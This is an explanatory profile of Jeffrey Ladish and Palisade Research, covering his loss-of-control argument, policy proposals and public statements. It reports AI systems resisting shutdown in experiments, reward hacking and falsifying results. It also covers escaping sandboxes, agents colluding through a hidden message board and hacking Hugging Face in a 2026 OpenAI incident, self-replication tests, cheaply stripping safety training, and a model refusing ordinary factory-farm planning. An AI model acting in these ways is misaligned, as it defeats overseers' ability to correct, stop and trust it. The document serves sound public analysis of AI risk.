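# Jeffrey Ladish on losing control of AI, superintelligence and halting its development

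## Who is Jeffrey Ladish, and where are these views set out?

Jeffrey Ladish is the executive director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs experiments on AI systems and uses the results to warn politicians and the public. Ladish's central claim is that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, before anyone knows how to keep it under human control. Ladish proposes that the United States and China agree to hold back from the most dangerous kind of AI development, and that each be able to check that the other complies.

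### Career

Ladish came to AI risk from computer security and the study of other catastrophes. SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish* (2025), a biography written for a Singapore conference on AI, credits Ladish with helping, through Ladish's consultancy, Gordian, to build the information security programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Shorter biographies leave out the consultancy, so a reader could easily take Ladish for a former Anthropic researcher. Information security, which means keeping intruders out of a company's systems, is a different job from studying how AI models acquire their goals, the subject of most of Ladish's public argument.

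The Singapore biography also mentions research on emerging biological threats and the risks of nuclear war. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Ladish recalled spending "a year or two" on biosecurity policy with Megan Palmer at Stanford. Ladish took from that work a habit of asking who would carry out an attack and why. Ladish argued that bioterrorism is rare mainly because few capable people want to kill on that scale. Ransomware is common because the motive is money and the criminals already exist, so it is easy to predict that they will use AI. Ladish found it much harder to bring into the discussion AI systems that can act for themselves and improve themselves, and thought that assessments that leave them out miss the most important part. An AI system that pursued its own goals would be a new kind of attacker, whose motives nobody has been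 able to observe.

Ladish has advised the White House, the Department of Defense and congressional offices, according to Palisade Research. The published biographies don't give dates or describe the advice.

### The terms of the argument

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems, possibly permanently. Current misbehaviour falls well short of that. When a model ignores an order to shut down, the user can cut off its access, or OpenAI can "pull the plug in the data center", as Ladish said in *All Compute Is Food*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People would lose control if pulling the plug stopped working, for instance because copies of the system were running on thousands of unidentified machines.

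Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) traces the phrase "loss of control" through California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and warns that policymakers still have no shared, usable definition of it. Ladish's organisation uses the phrase in one of its more severe senses, writing in its literature of losing control "forever".

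A superintelligent system would far outperform the best humans in fields as different as hacking, chemistry, negotiation and military planning. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, falls short of that but has performed at an expert level in one field, hacking. In November 2025 Palisade reported that it had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend and what is good for people. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Ladish's example is Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that refused to help anyone plan the logistics of a factory farm. Ladish says that Anthropic never intended this, so the model was misaligned by the first condition, although an animal welfare campaigner might say that it met the second. Later Claude models do help with this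 kind of planning.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for results. For example, a model attempts a programming problem many times, a checking program tests whether the code works, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Before this, companies mostly trained models to imitate human writing. The newer method lets a model find solutions that no person demonstrated, but the model also picks up some habits that nobody chose. Ladish traces much of the current misbehaviour to this.

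Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. One system might discover a cheaper way to train models and use it to produce a more capable successor, which would then find the next improvement sooner. Automating AI research is the first step in this process. Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged in a 2026 statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduced in full, that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".

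Compute is the advanced chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. A small desktop computer can run a small model, while the largest models need buildings full of specialised chips. The title of the May 2026 interview comes from a comparison Ladish drew with cooking. Early humans could digest few of the things around them until fire turned many more into food. Similarly, a capable enough AI system might learn to run on machines that current models can't run on.

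### Palisade Research and its methods

Palisade Research was founded in 2023. Its first publication, that October, described how it had spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Ladish told AXRP that most people in the field would have guessed this was possible. The team wanted to test that guess and especially to "make this point clearly in public". Much of Palisade's work since then has also consisted of experiments with results that a non-specialist can easily explain to others.

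Palisade's stated mission has changed. The older version, which still appears in Impala's charity profile *Palisade Research*, is to research the offensive capabilities of present AI systems to understand the risk of losing control of them. In the current version, research is no longer the whole mission but a way to help people and institutions gain the understanding they need to avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". The experiments have changed too. In 2024 Palisade built a tool that cloned people's voices from public recordings and a browser extension that slanted the wording of web pages. Both showed what a malicious person could do with AI. From 2025 its best-known studies looked at what AI systems do unprompted, such as cheating at chess by tampering with the game, or disabling a shutdown script to finish a task.

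Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising post from December 2025, explains how these studies are supposed to reach decision-makers. The press picks up a striking result, and Palisade's staff then take it to government offices in person. Dave Kasten, the head of policy, works in Washington full time, and the organisation had briefed dozens of officials and members of Congress in the preceding year. Much of the briefing concerns other people's research. Palisade's staff found that officials had often not seen the trend lines from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, or the written reasoning that Apollo Research had collected from models in its tests for scheming. Palisade also wants to help draft policy proposals now, so that politicians have them ready if events suddenly alarm them.

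One of Palisade's early briefings held up well. By Ladish's account, a Palisade team told congressional and administration staff around the end of 2024 that AI agents able to hack with little human help were coming. The team expected this because OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems. In September 2025, Palisade showed OpenAI's o3 breaking into three connected machines on a simulated company network and extracting data from the most protected one. However, Ladish was recalling the briefing eighteen months later, and he was unsure which models had been out when it took place.

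Results can change when they are relayed this way. The fundraising post quotes Representative Scott Perry, who cited Palisade in a House hearing and said that AI had sometimes chosen "to further its goals" over those of its programmers. Ladish reads the shutdown study more narrowly. The models seemed intent on completing a task that a user had given them, and Ladish does not think they had a settled wish to survive. Perry's sentence is defensible, but a listener could take it to mean that the AI had private ambitions.

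Palisade has more recently turned to film. Petr Lebedev, who leads this work, spent four years as a writer and director at the YouTube science channel Veritasium. Palisade opened its own channel on 19 February 2026 with a major video project. To reach a wide audience, staff have also appeared on Steve Bannon's programme *The War Room* and at the SXSW festival in Sydney. Palisade regularly advises Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, and it helped Nate Soares prepare for interviews about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

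Ladish leads Palisade Research, which took in $3.2 million and spent $1.5 million in 2024, according to Impala, with no single funder supplying half of the revenue. By December 2025 it had about seven months of funds left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, had offered to match donations up to $1,133,000. Palisade's head of strategy, Eli Tyre, also supports grantmaking at that fund. Small donors appear to contribute much less than institutions. The *Palisade Research* page on the donation platform Every showed $52,667 from four supporters at one point in the campaign, although Palisade asked people considering larger gifts to contact it directly.

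So Ladish has a professional interest in the public taking this risk seriously, and an alarming experiment helps the organisation more than a dull one. That is a reason to look closely at how each study was set up, but a weak reason to dismiss the studies, since Palisade publishes the raw records of its shutdown experiments and outsiders have used them to dispute its interpretation. It has also published less dramatic findings. A February 2025 project with the RAND Corporation suggested that extra training on biological texts was unlikely to make a model a better laboratory assistant for an attacker, although other techniques probably would. Palisade also concedes in the fundraising post that such behavioural research mostly yields "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal much less about when or why it will.

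### Where the views are set out

Ladish has not laid out his whole case in a book or long essay. Readers have to piece it together from interviews, forum writing and short posts, and his emphasis changes over time.

Ladish's AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, published on 30 April 2024, is mostly about security: how easily safety training can be removed, how thieves might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what AI adds to phishing. Red lines for AI development come up towards the end. His interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast followed in February 2025, around the time of Palisade's chess study, and has chapters on how people might lose control of AI and why an AI system would turn against them. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so this was a friendly setting. Another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, released a copy of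 the interview with a transcript, under the title *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*.

DemystifySci's *Machine Intelligence and the End of History* was less friendly, at least at first. Its hosts introduced the conversation by saying that earlier guests had left them "insufficiently concerned" about AI, and reported being warier by the end. It is episode 301, and its listing has no date or transcript.

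Ladish has posted and commented for years on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers debate, including in long exchanges with critics of the chess and shutdown studies. These exchanges are useful because they are in writing and the people replying know the technical details. Palisade's fundraising post of 18 December 2025 also appeared there. It represents the organisation's position, and Ladish's personal views may go further.

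The fullest single source is a interview of two hours and thirteen minutes that The Cognitive Revolution released on 24 May 2026. It covers shutdown resistance, the state of alignment, AI systems that copy themselves between servers, and how rogue systems might sustain themselves. The transcript is machine-generated and at one point renders OpenAI's o3 as "A3 opening eyes". The host, Nathan Labenz, also puts Ladish's views more starkly than Ladish does. Labenz says in the introduction that an international agreement is the only strategy Ladish really believes will work. Ladish himself says in his closing answer that such coordination is where "most of my hope is", and that its purpose would be to buy time for research into how models work internally. That answer lasts less than four minutes and contains nearly everything the interview offers on a deal between the United States and China.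 There seems to have been no comparable interview between June and early December 2026.

The weakest part of the record is X (formerly Twitter), where Ladish and Palisade often speak first. The shutdown finding came out there as a thread before any fuller account existed, and a team that included Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, began its own investigation at that stage. Ladish later acknowledged that the resulting confusion was "maybe a little bit on us". Many of Ladish's posts now survive only in other people's quotations, usually without the rest of the thread or the replies. These quotations are fair evidence that Ladish took a position on a given day, but they are not a reliable guide to the conditions attached to it.

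## Why does Ladish think superintelligent AI could escape human control?

Ladish's argument begins with the unwanted habits that models pick up in reinforcement learning. He thinks the most obvious is a task-completion drive, a trained tendency to finish a task even when doing so violates other instructions. If a user tells the model to solve a problem only under certain conditions, it may solve the problem and ignore the conditions.

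### From cheating to the wrong goals

Models also learn to cheat, because they can sometimes pass an automatic test without doing the work and get the same reward. In the May 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish pointed to a new METR report on the risk of losing control of AI. He said the evaluators had spent most of their effort on stopping models from cheating or working out how well the models had really done. Models cheated more as the tasks got harder, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were about to cheat. METR (2026) likewise reported that agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" on hard tasks.

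Ladish grants that companies will have to try to fix this, since customers don't want faked work. But companies can most easily correct what they can check. They will eventually find out whether software works, while nobody can tell during training whether a decision will leave humanity better off in twenty or fifty years. If models are least trustworthy where checking is hardest, a powerful system would be least trustworthy about the long-term good of humanity.

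This step is an extrapolation. Cheating on a programming task shows that the reward was a poor measure of what the developers wanted, but not what goals a much more capable system would have for people. Good behaviour learned on easy cases might carry over to hard ones.

Ladish does not think that today's models intend to act against humanity. In May 2026, Ladish estimated that they could sustain a task for 12 or 24 hours, considered that too short to steer the world towards anything, and so called them neither aligned nor misaligned in the deeper sense. Ladish compared them to well-trained dogs, which don't bite and don't eat the dinner off the table when their owner leaves the room. Whether a dog cares about its owner is a separate question, and Ladish thinks most current alignment work deals only with the model's behaviour.

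However, the companies intend to build systems that can run a business or a political campaign, and those systems will need lasting goals. Ladish worries that the systems will acquire whichever goals led to success in training. For example, a system might be strongly motivated to excel at mathematics and programming but not care whether diseases get cured or children do well at school. With enough power and resources, it could pursue its mathematics while people "get shunted off to the side", even if it hated no one.

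### The benevolent basin

Nathan Labenz, the host, put to Ladish the more hopeful view that training can settle a model into a "benevolent basin", a region of good character. With enough training on virtues and written principles, a model might come to want to be good and stay that way. Labenz would have called this insane five years earlier, but Claude had since impressed him. When Claude models talk freely to one another, they drift into blissful conversation, which Labenz placed in the best 1% of outcomes one might have expected.

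Ladish took "very little" comfort from this. Ladish agreed that Claude's moral advice is often excellent and called this a reason to be marginally more optimistic. But it is easier to train a model to say moral things than to have moral motives, and a model can do the first without the second. Ladish would think Labenz a very good person if Labenz gave advice as good as Claude's, but would not trust Labenz at all if Labenz also lied as often as Claude does. Few people both give such good advice and lie so often, but Ladish considers the combination normal in models, including Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

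Ladish also compares AI training to growing up in a religious community with many rules, where Ladish learned to look like "a very good Christian boy" and behave differently when nobody was watching. Ladish expects that developers who train away every visible fault will get models that look good in the same way.

Ladish disputes the assumption that AI systems will deceive only if they learn it from humans, and he uses orchids as a counterexample. The flowers of some species look like a bee or wasp, and an insect that tries to mate with one carries its pollen to the next and gets nothing in return. The orchid has no mind or malice, and natural selection kept the shape because it worked. Ladish concludes that models, too, naturally tend toward deception, and that honesty is an unusual achievement of human culture. Training in competitive settings would strengthen this tendency, because a model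 that learns to negotiate, make money or spy on a rival country earns rewards for misleading people.

The orchid shows that deception needs no bad intent. It's weaker evidence about what training will produce, because no one inspects the results of evolution, whereas developers choose what to reward and can penalise the lies they catch. The argument therefore depends on developers failing to catch enough lies, which is again the problem of checking. The case for the basin is also incomplete, because a model gives up nothing by behaving well in conversation. A better test is how it behaves when cheating would benefit it and be hard to detect. Ladish accepts a version of this test, and would count it as significant progress if models stopped cheating on work that is hard to verify.

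One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may exploit loopholes there, so that it doesn't come to treat cheating as part of its character. Ladish thought this was worth trying but called it a patch. He doubted that any such patch would keep working under intense training unless researchers understood much better how training shapes a model's motives.

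### Why unplugging might not work

When Tristan Harris described AI misbehaviour on Jon Stewart's television programme, Stewart asked how dangerous something could be if you could kill it by unplugging its brain. Ladish thought the question was reasonable, but replied that people might have to shut down the whole internet to stop a system that had hacked its way onto a million computers.

To hold power permanently, AI systems would also need chips, electricity and repairs. Ladish thinks they could either run the whole supply chain themselves, from mines to chip factories, or get people to run it for them. In either case, people would also have to be unable to stop them. Relying on people might not involve violence or even lawbreaking. If the law let AI agents own property, capable ones could accumulate most of it and pay people to maintain the data centres. Ladish doubts this arrangement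 would last, because a superintelligent system could eventually design better maintenance workers than humans.

More compute lets a system make and test more plans, so Ladish expects a strategic system to seek it whatever its final goal. In 2026, Palisade tested one way of getting it by instructing Qwen models, which anyone can download, to break into a series of computers with known weaknesses and set up working copies of themselves on each. The models succeeded in a fair share of attempts, and Ladish said they could not have done it at all a year earlier. The test measured ability, so it is not evidence that a model would choose to do this. It also left out a hard part of the problem, finding the small minority of computers with suitable chips.

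A capable system might also try to run where nobody reads its reasoning. Ladish thought that a few thousand unmonitored copies could be enough to plan an attack on an AI company, where most of the compute is. For this reason, Ladish was alarmed when Claude Mythos Preview escaped its container, a sealed-off computing environment, having expected that ability to be a couple of years away. The model emailed a researcher from inside Anthropic's defences but did not copy itself out, which Ladish believed would be significantly harder.

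Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the inference that AI systems are likely to resist control because doing so would be useful to them. He points out that staying switched on may help with one of a system's goals without serving its goals as a whole. A system might also value human welfare or respect people's preferences, and a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. Predicting that AI systems will resist control therefore requires assumptions about which goals they have and how much weight each one carries.

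The same objection applies to seeking compute. Ladish supplies the missing assumption that training AI on tasks whose success can be checked will give it no concern for people, or too little to matter. Believers in the benevolent basin dispute this, and studying current models can't settle the question if, as Ladish says, they don't yet have lasting goals.

### The shutdown study

Palisade's best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive study of its kind. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

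The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user also told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

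Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. They suggested that the models had been told both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so, without being told clearly which instruction took priority. In the reasoning they read from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model treated the mathematics as its main goal and often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When they rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took priority and to explain how to comply, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the smaller OpenAI model o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models still never resisted when the instructions added that a newer model would replace the one being shut down. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

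Ladish replied that a survival drive and confusion were not the only possible explanations. Palisade's main hypothesis had been a task-completion drive, which the DeepMind experiments were not mainly designed to test. Ladish added that Palisade had tried the DeepMind team's exact wording and some models still resisted. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, because that team did not test Grok 4, which accounted for most of the remaining resistance in Palisade's figures. Ladish's preferred example in the interview was o3, which is a weaker case because a plain instruction from the user had already cut its resistance to 2%.

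If a model understands what the user wants but disregards it, Ladish sees a problem with the model's motives. Ladish thinks this happens much more often than misunderstanding, but would "love to know" of evidence that the models were merely confused.

The two experiments are strong evidence against a strong wish to survive, because a model with such a wish should have resisted replacement whether or not it had finished its work. They do much less to distinguish confusion from a drive to complete tasks. A clearer instruction removes doubt about what the user wants, but it also gives the model a stronger reason to stop, so both explanations predict less resistance.

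Grok 4's 67% resistance rate is the best evidence for Ladish's reading, because by then the instruction left little room for confusion. But Grok 4 was one of thirteen models, and Thorstad suggests that the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Thorstad also notes that nothing in the experiment involved significant harm, so the rates are weak evidence of what a model would do when lives were at stake. In February 2026, Palisade Research repeated the experiment with a model controlling a robot. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

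### Two ways it could go

Ladish is unsure how quickly AI systems might improve and described two scenarios to The Cognitive Revolution. In one, recursive self-improvement quickly makes models far more capable, and they find uses for compute that people had expected to be years away. In Ladish's example, Labenz tries to run an AI model on a small desktop computer. A rogue system could replace that model with a more efficient version that gave the same answers, and use the spare capacity for itself without Labenz noticing. Ladish expects people to lose control quickly in this scenario, so any safeguards would have to be in place before the improvement began.

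In the other scenario, progress continues at roughly its present pace. AI agents become superhuman at parts of hacking but remain poor at managing long projects. People keep an advantage in strategy and coordination and use their own agents to defend important systems. Self-spreading AI programs might infest poorly protected computers but not well-defended ones. Governments might hack one another without the victims knowing, which Ladish finds frightening in itself. People would stay in control only until models surpassed them at strategy too.

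Ladish's position is more moderate than some summaries of it, because he includes a gradual scenario in which loss of control is not inevitable and good security can postpone it. He gave no probability for either scenario.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In the same interview Ladish called it "great news" that models did not seem to be scheming over the long term or pursuing misaligned goals strategically. Two months later OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested this judgement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models had got around the controls that kept them off the internet during tests of their hacking ability. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of it. Agents meant to work separately had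 found ways to leave one another messages, starting in training runs in May.

The causes closely fit the first part of Ladish's argument. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model. Elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on, and the training had reinforced it. Compared with the shutdown study, this is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen tendencies that developers don't want.

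Whether the agents were scheming depends on the definition. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as "the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems", and the goals need not be long-term. By that definition, some of the agents were probably scheming. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) reported in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 7% of the transcripts contained results that an agent had deliberately falsified, although the examples the investigators found were tests and easy to spot.

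Their aims were narrow, however. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it, and the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for what they expected, and the extra effort did not improve their scores. Before the incident came to light, METR had reported that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The investigators' summary does not clearly contradict that report or Ladish's statement in May.

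The incident makes the statement less reassuring. Ladish had argued that models could not sustain a plan beyond a day or so, but these agents kept a project going for much longer by leaving notes for others. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported that they passed their work on to two later generations of agents, which went undetected for weeks. OpenAI also found that some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Ladish had predicted that strategic systems would gather resources in this way, though these agents had no apparent ambition beyond a test score.

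There is also evidence on the other side. Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. A critic could reasonably blame the incident on a badly protected test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* rejects that reading, arguing that this was a misaligned AI going rogue even if it was, in a sense, only doing what it was told. The hundredfold drop suggests that safeguards can suppress such behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the underlying motives, which are Ladish's concern. The independent investigators worked almost entirely with data from 7 to 13 July and could not assess the activity before or after.

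Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Ladish rewrote the company's statement in plain language and in the company's voice. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes the post on X, in which Ladish wrote that the model "tried really hard to hack out of its sandbox" to find the answer to a test problem. This describes a model driven to complete its task and doesn't mention a wish to escape. But Ladish wrote it in July, a month before the fuller reports described how the agents had worked together.

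The agents' cooperation is relevant to the gradual scenario, in which people stay in control because they are better at strategy and coordination. The agents divided up the work and shared what they found, but also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI was still able to stop the tests, lock away the main model and suspend some of its training, but it was slow to do so. One of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the security alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

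## What does Ladish want halted, and which public calls has Ladish backed?

Two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that it would be "pretty insane" for AI companies to go ahead now with full recursive self-improvement and hand AI development over to AI systems entirely. Ladish still wants companies to keep making products that help people in their work and lives, and considers medical research, including the search for cancer cures, a great use of AI.

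### Where the line falls

The proposal turns on the words "full" and "entirely", but Ladish did not say how much automation would be too much. It clearly allows a programmer to ask a model to fix some code, and clearly rules out a company letting its AI systems choose the experiments, run them and train their own successor. Much of the work at the leading companies now falls in between. A government that wanted to adopt the proposal would first have to decide where the limit is. Otherwise a company could automate one more stage of its research every few months and deny each time that it had handed over the whole process.

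In the same answer, Ladish also described the target more broadly, imagining a deal in which the United States and China both want to push hard on useful AI but see a danger in "autonomous capabilities that could really undermine human control". A model can have such capabilities without recursive self-improvement. For example, the Qwen models that copied themselves between computers in Palisade's test came from ordinary training. On this broader reading, a halt would also restrict what people train by conventional means. The narrower version is probably the better guide because Ladish spelled it out.

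Ladish also objects that companies keep applying reinforcement learning to harder and harder tasks. Ladish expects the resulting models to get better at predicting the people who check them, and to have a clear incentive to deceive those people. Ladish would like many more ambitious attempts at other approaches, and wanted to learn more about one of them, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI". But Ladish did not propose banning reinforcement learning, so a halt to recursive self-improvement would leave in place the kind of training that Ladish blames for today's misbehaviour. The halt would keep people in charge of AI development while researchers tried to fix the problem.

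### When development could resume

Ladish wants development to go ahead only once people understand well enough what drives and motivates AI agents. Ladish expects this understanding to come from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Ladish thinks behavioural tests alone would not be enough, because future models may be able to recognise a test and behave well only during it.

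Ladish called it "totally plausible" that people would be ready to let AI systems safely take over AI development in five years, or in ten, which would be 2031 or 2036 counting from 2026. Ladish did not offer this as a forecast or as a proposed length for the halt, and added that researchers might need more time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a grim and widely read scenario in 2025, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That date is later but not quite comparable, because superintelligence would presumably come some time after AI systems took over AI development.

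Ladish did not say what researchers would have to demonstrate, or who would judge whether they had done it.

Ladish puts most of the hope in an international agreement, which leaves room for other approaches. The host's summary, that only an agreement will work, is stronger than that. An agreement wouldn't make anything safe by itself, because the researchers could still fail. Ladish thought they would probably succeed, and that with the extra time people would have "a good shot".

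### Has the position hardened?

Ladish was already worried about recursive self-improvement in the AXRP interview of April 2024, but raised it mainly in connection with companies that publish their models' weights, because someone might build a self-improving system on top of a published model or from what they learned by taking one apart. Ladish also doubted that fine-tuning, the extra training that companies give a model after its main training, would be enough to align a system with general human-level abilities. Even if it were, the safeguards would probably make the system less powerful, which would give a competitor who stole the weights a reason to remove the safeguards.

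By October 2025 Ladish was concerned about the leading companies' own plans. Ladish wrote that developing superintelligence under intense competitive pressure, with anything like the current level of understanding, "would be insane". In May 2026 Ladish used almost the same wording about recursive self-improvement, which would begin before anyone had a superintelligent system, so a ban starting there would take effect sooner.

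This is only weak evidence that Ladish's position hardened. Ladish may have been answering a different question, and the idea of red lines, or limits that no developer may cross, had already come up in the 2024 interview. Ladish's proposed remedy did clearly change. In 2026 Ladish wanted a particular activity stopped, and had a condition for restarting it and a rough idea of how long that might take.

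### The public calls

Ladish has certainly signed one of the major public calls for limits on AI, and very probably a second.

The one public call that Ladish certainly backed is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its *Individual Signatories* lists Ladish among the initial signatories. Jeremy Schlatter, who led the shutdown study, also signed. The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, no such agreement existed.

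The organisers of the Global Call do not endorse any specific red line, so signing it is weak evidence of which limits a person supports. One of their examples, which is close to Ladish's position, would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". As written, a company's own executives could presumably give that authorisation, but Ladish objects to handing over AI development even when the company has chosen to do it.

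Ladish probably signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ladish's "insane" remark under the heading of comments by signers. The quoted words support the statement but do not mention signing it. The demand for public support goes beyond what Ladish asked for in May 2026, when the only condition was better understanding.

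Ladish is not confirmed to have signed either of the two best-known public statements on AI risk from 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it.

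The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have been shorter than the halt Ladish wants but broader, since it covered the training of any sufficiently powerful system, regardless of who or what did the research. Mowshowitz complains that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as though they all wanted such a pause. Ladish's position is easy to misreport in the same way.

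### The industry's own calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Clark reported. A copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The statement was for employees of such companies, so the absence of outsiders like Ladish is not evidence of their views on it.

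The employees were worried about the same activity as Ladish, but they asked for the means to slow it down, and a person could sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet. Ladish thinks going ahead now would be a mistake.

Company leaders went further in the autumn. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory of the Global Call, argued for a slowdown in AI research (Deutscher, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). The following weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated these as new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

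Not everyone was persuaded. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, suggested that the companies might be making a strategic retreat. The head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, argued for running "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which cited The Guardian.

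By November the discussion had turned to how companies would measure a slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported Pachocki's suggestion that companies could use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to limit how capable their models may become. At the time, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research were unsettling many in the industry. A measured limit has an advantage over Ladish's proposal because it applies to a dangerous model however its developers made it, and nobody has to decide when automation has become "full".

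Amodei does not support a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a long international slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI systems.

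Ladish's position falls between Amodei's and Lifland's. Ladish wants to stop one activity outright, which Amodei's slowdown would not do, but would allow much of the research that Lifland wants to pause. Ladish is closer to Lifland on timing, because both think the necessary research could take many years. Ladish has no known public response to "Pacing the Frontier" or to the leaders' calls, but posts often on X and may well have commented there.

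### A halt might never end

Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that turned into a complete phase-out. But biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 soon resumed it under new safety rules.

An AI halt could easily become permanent, as one did in Germany, because nobody knows how to show that a capable system isn't hiding its intentions. Ladish's own argument makes that harder to show. If models learn to look trustworthy, no amount of good behaviour can justify lifting the halt, and the decision would depend entirely on interpretability research that might take decades.

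Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a related objection to the superintelligence statement. Ball would have stayed silent if the statement had just opposed superintelligence permanently, but could not see how existing research could proceed under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and had assumed the condition was a compromise to win over people like Ball.

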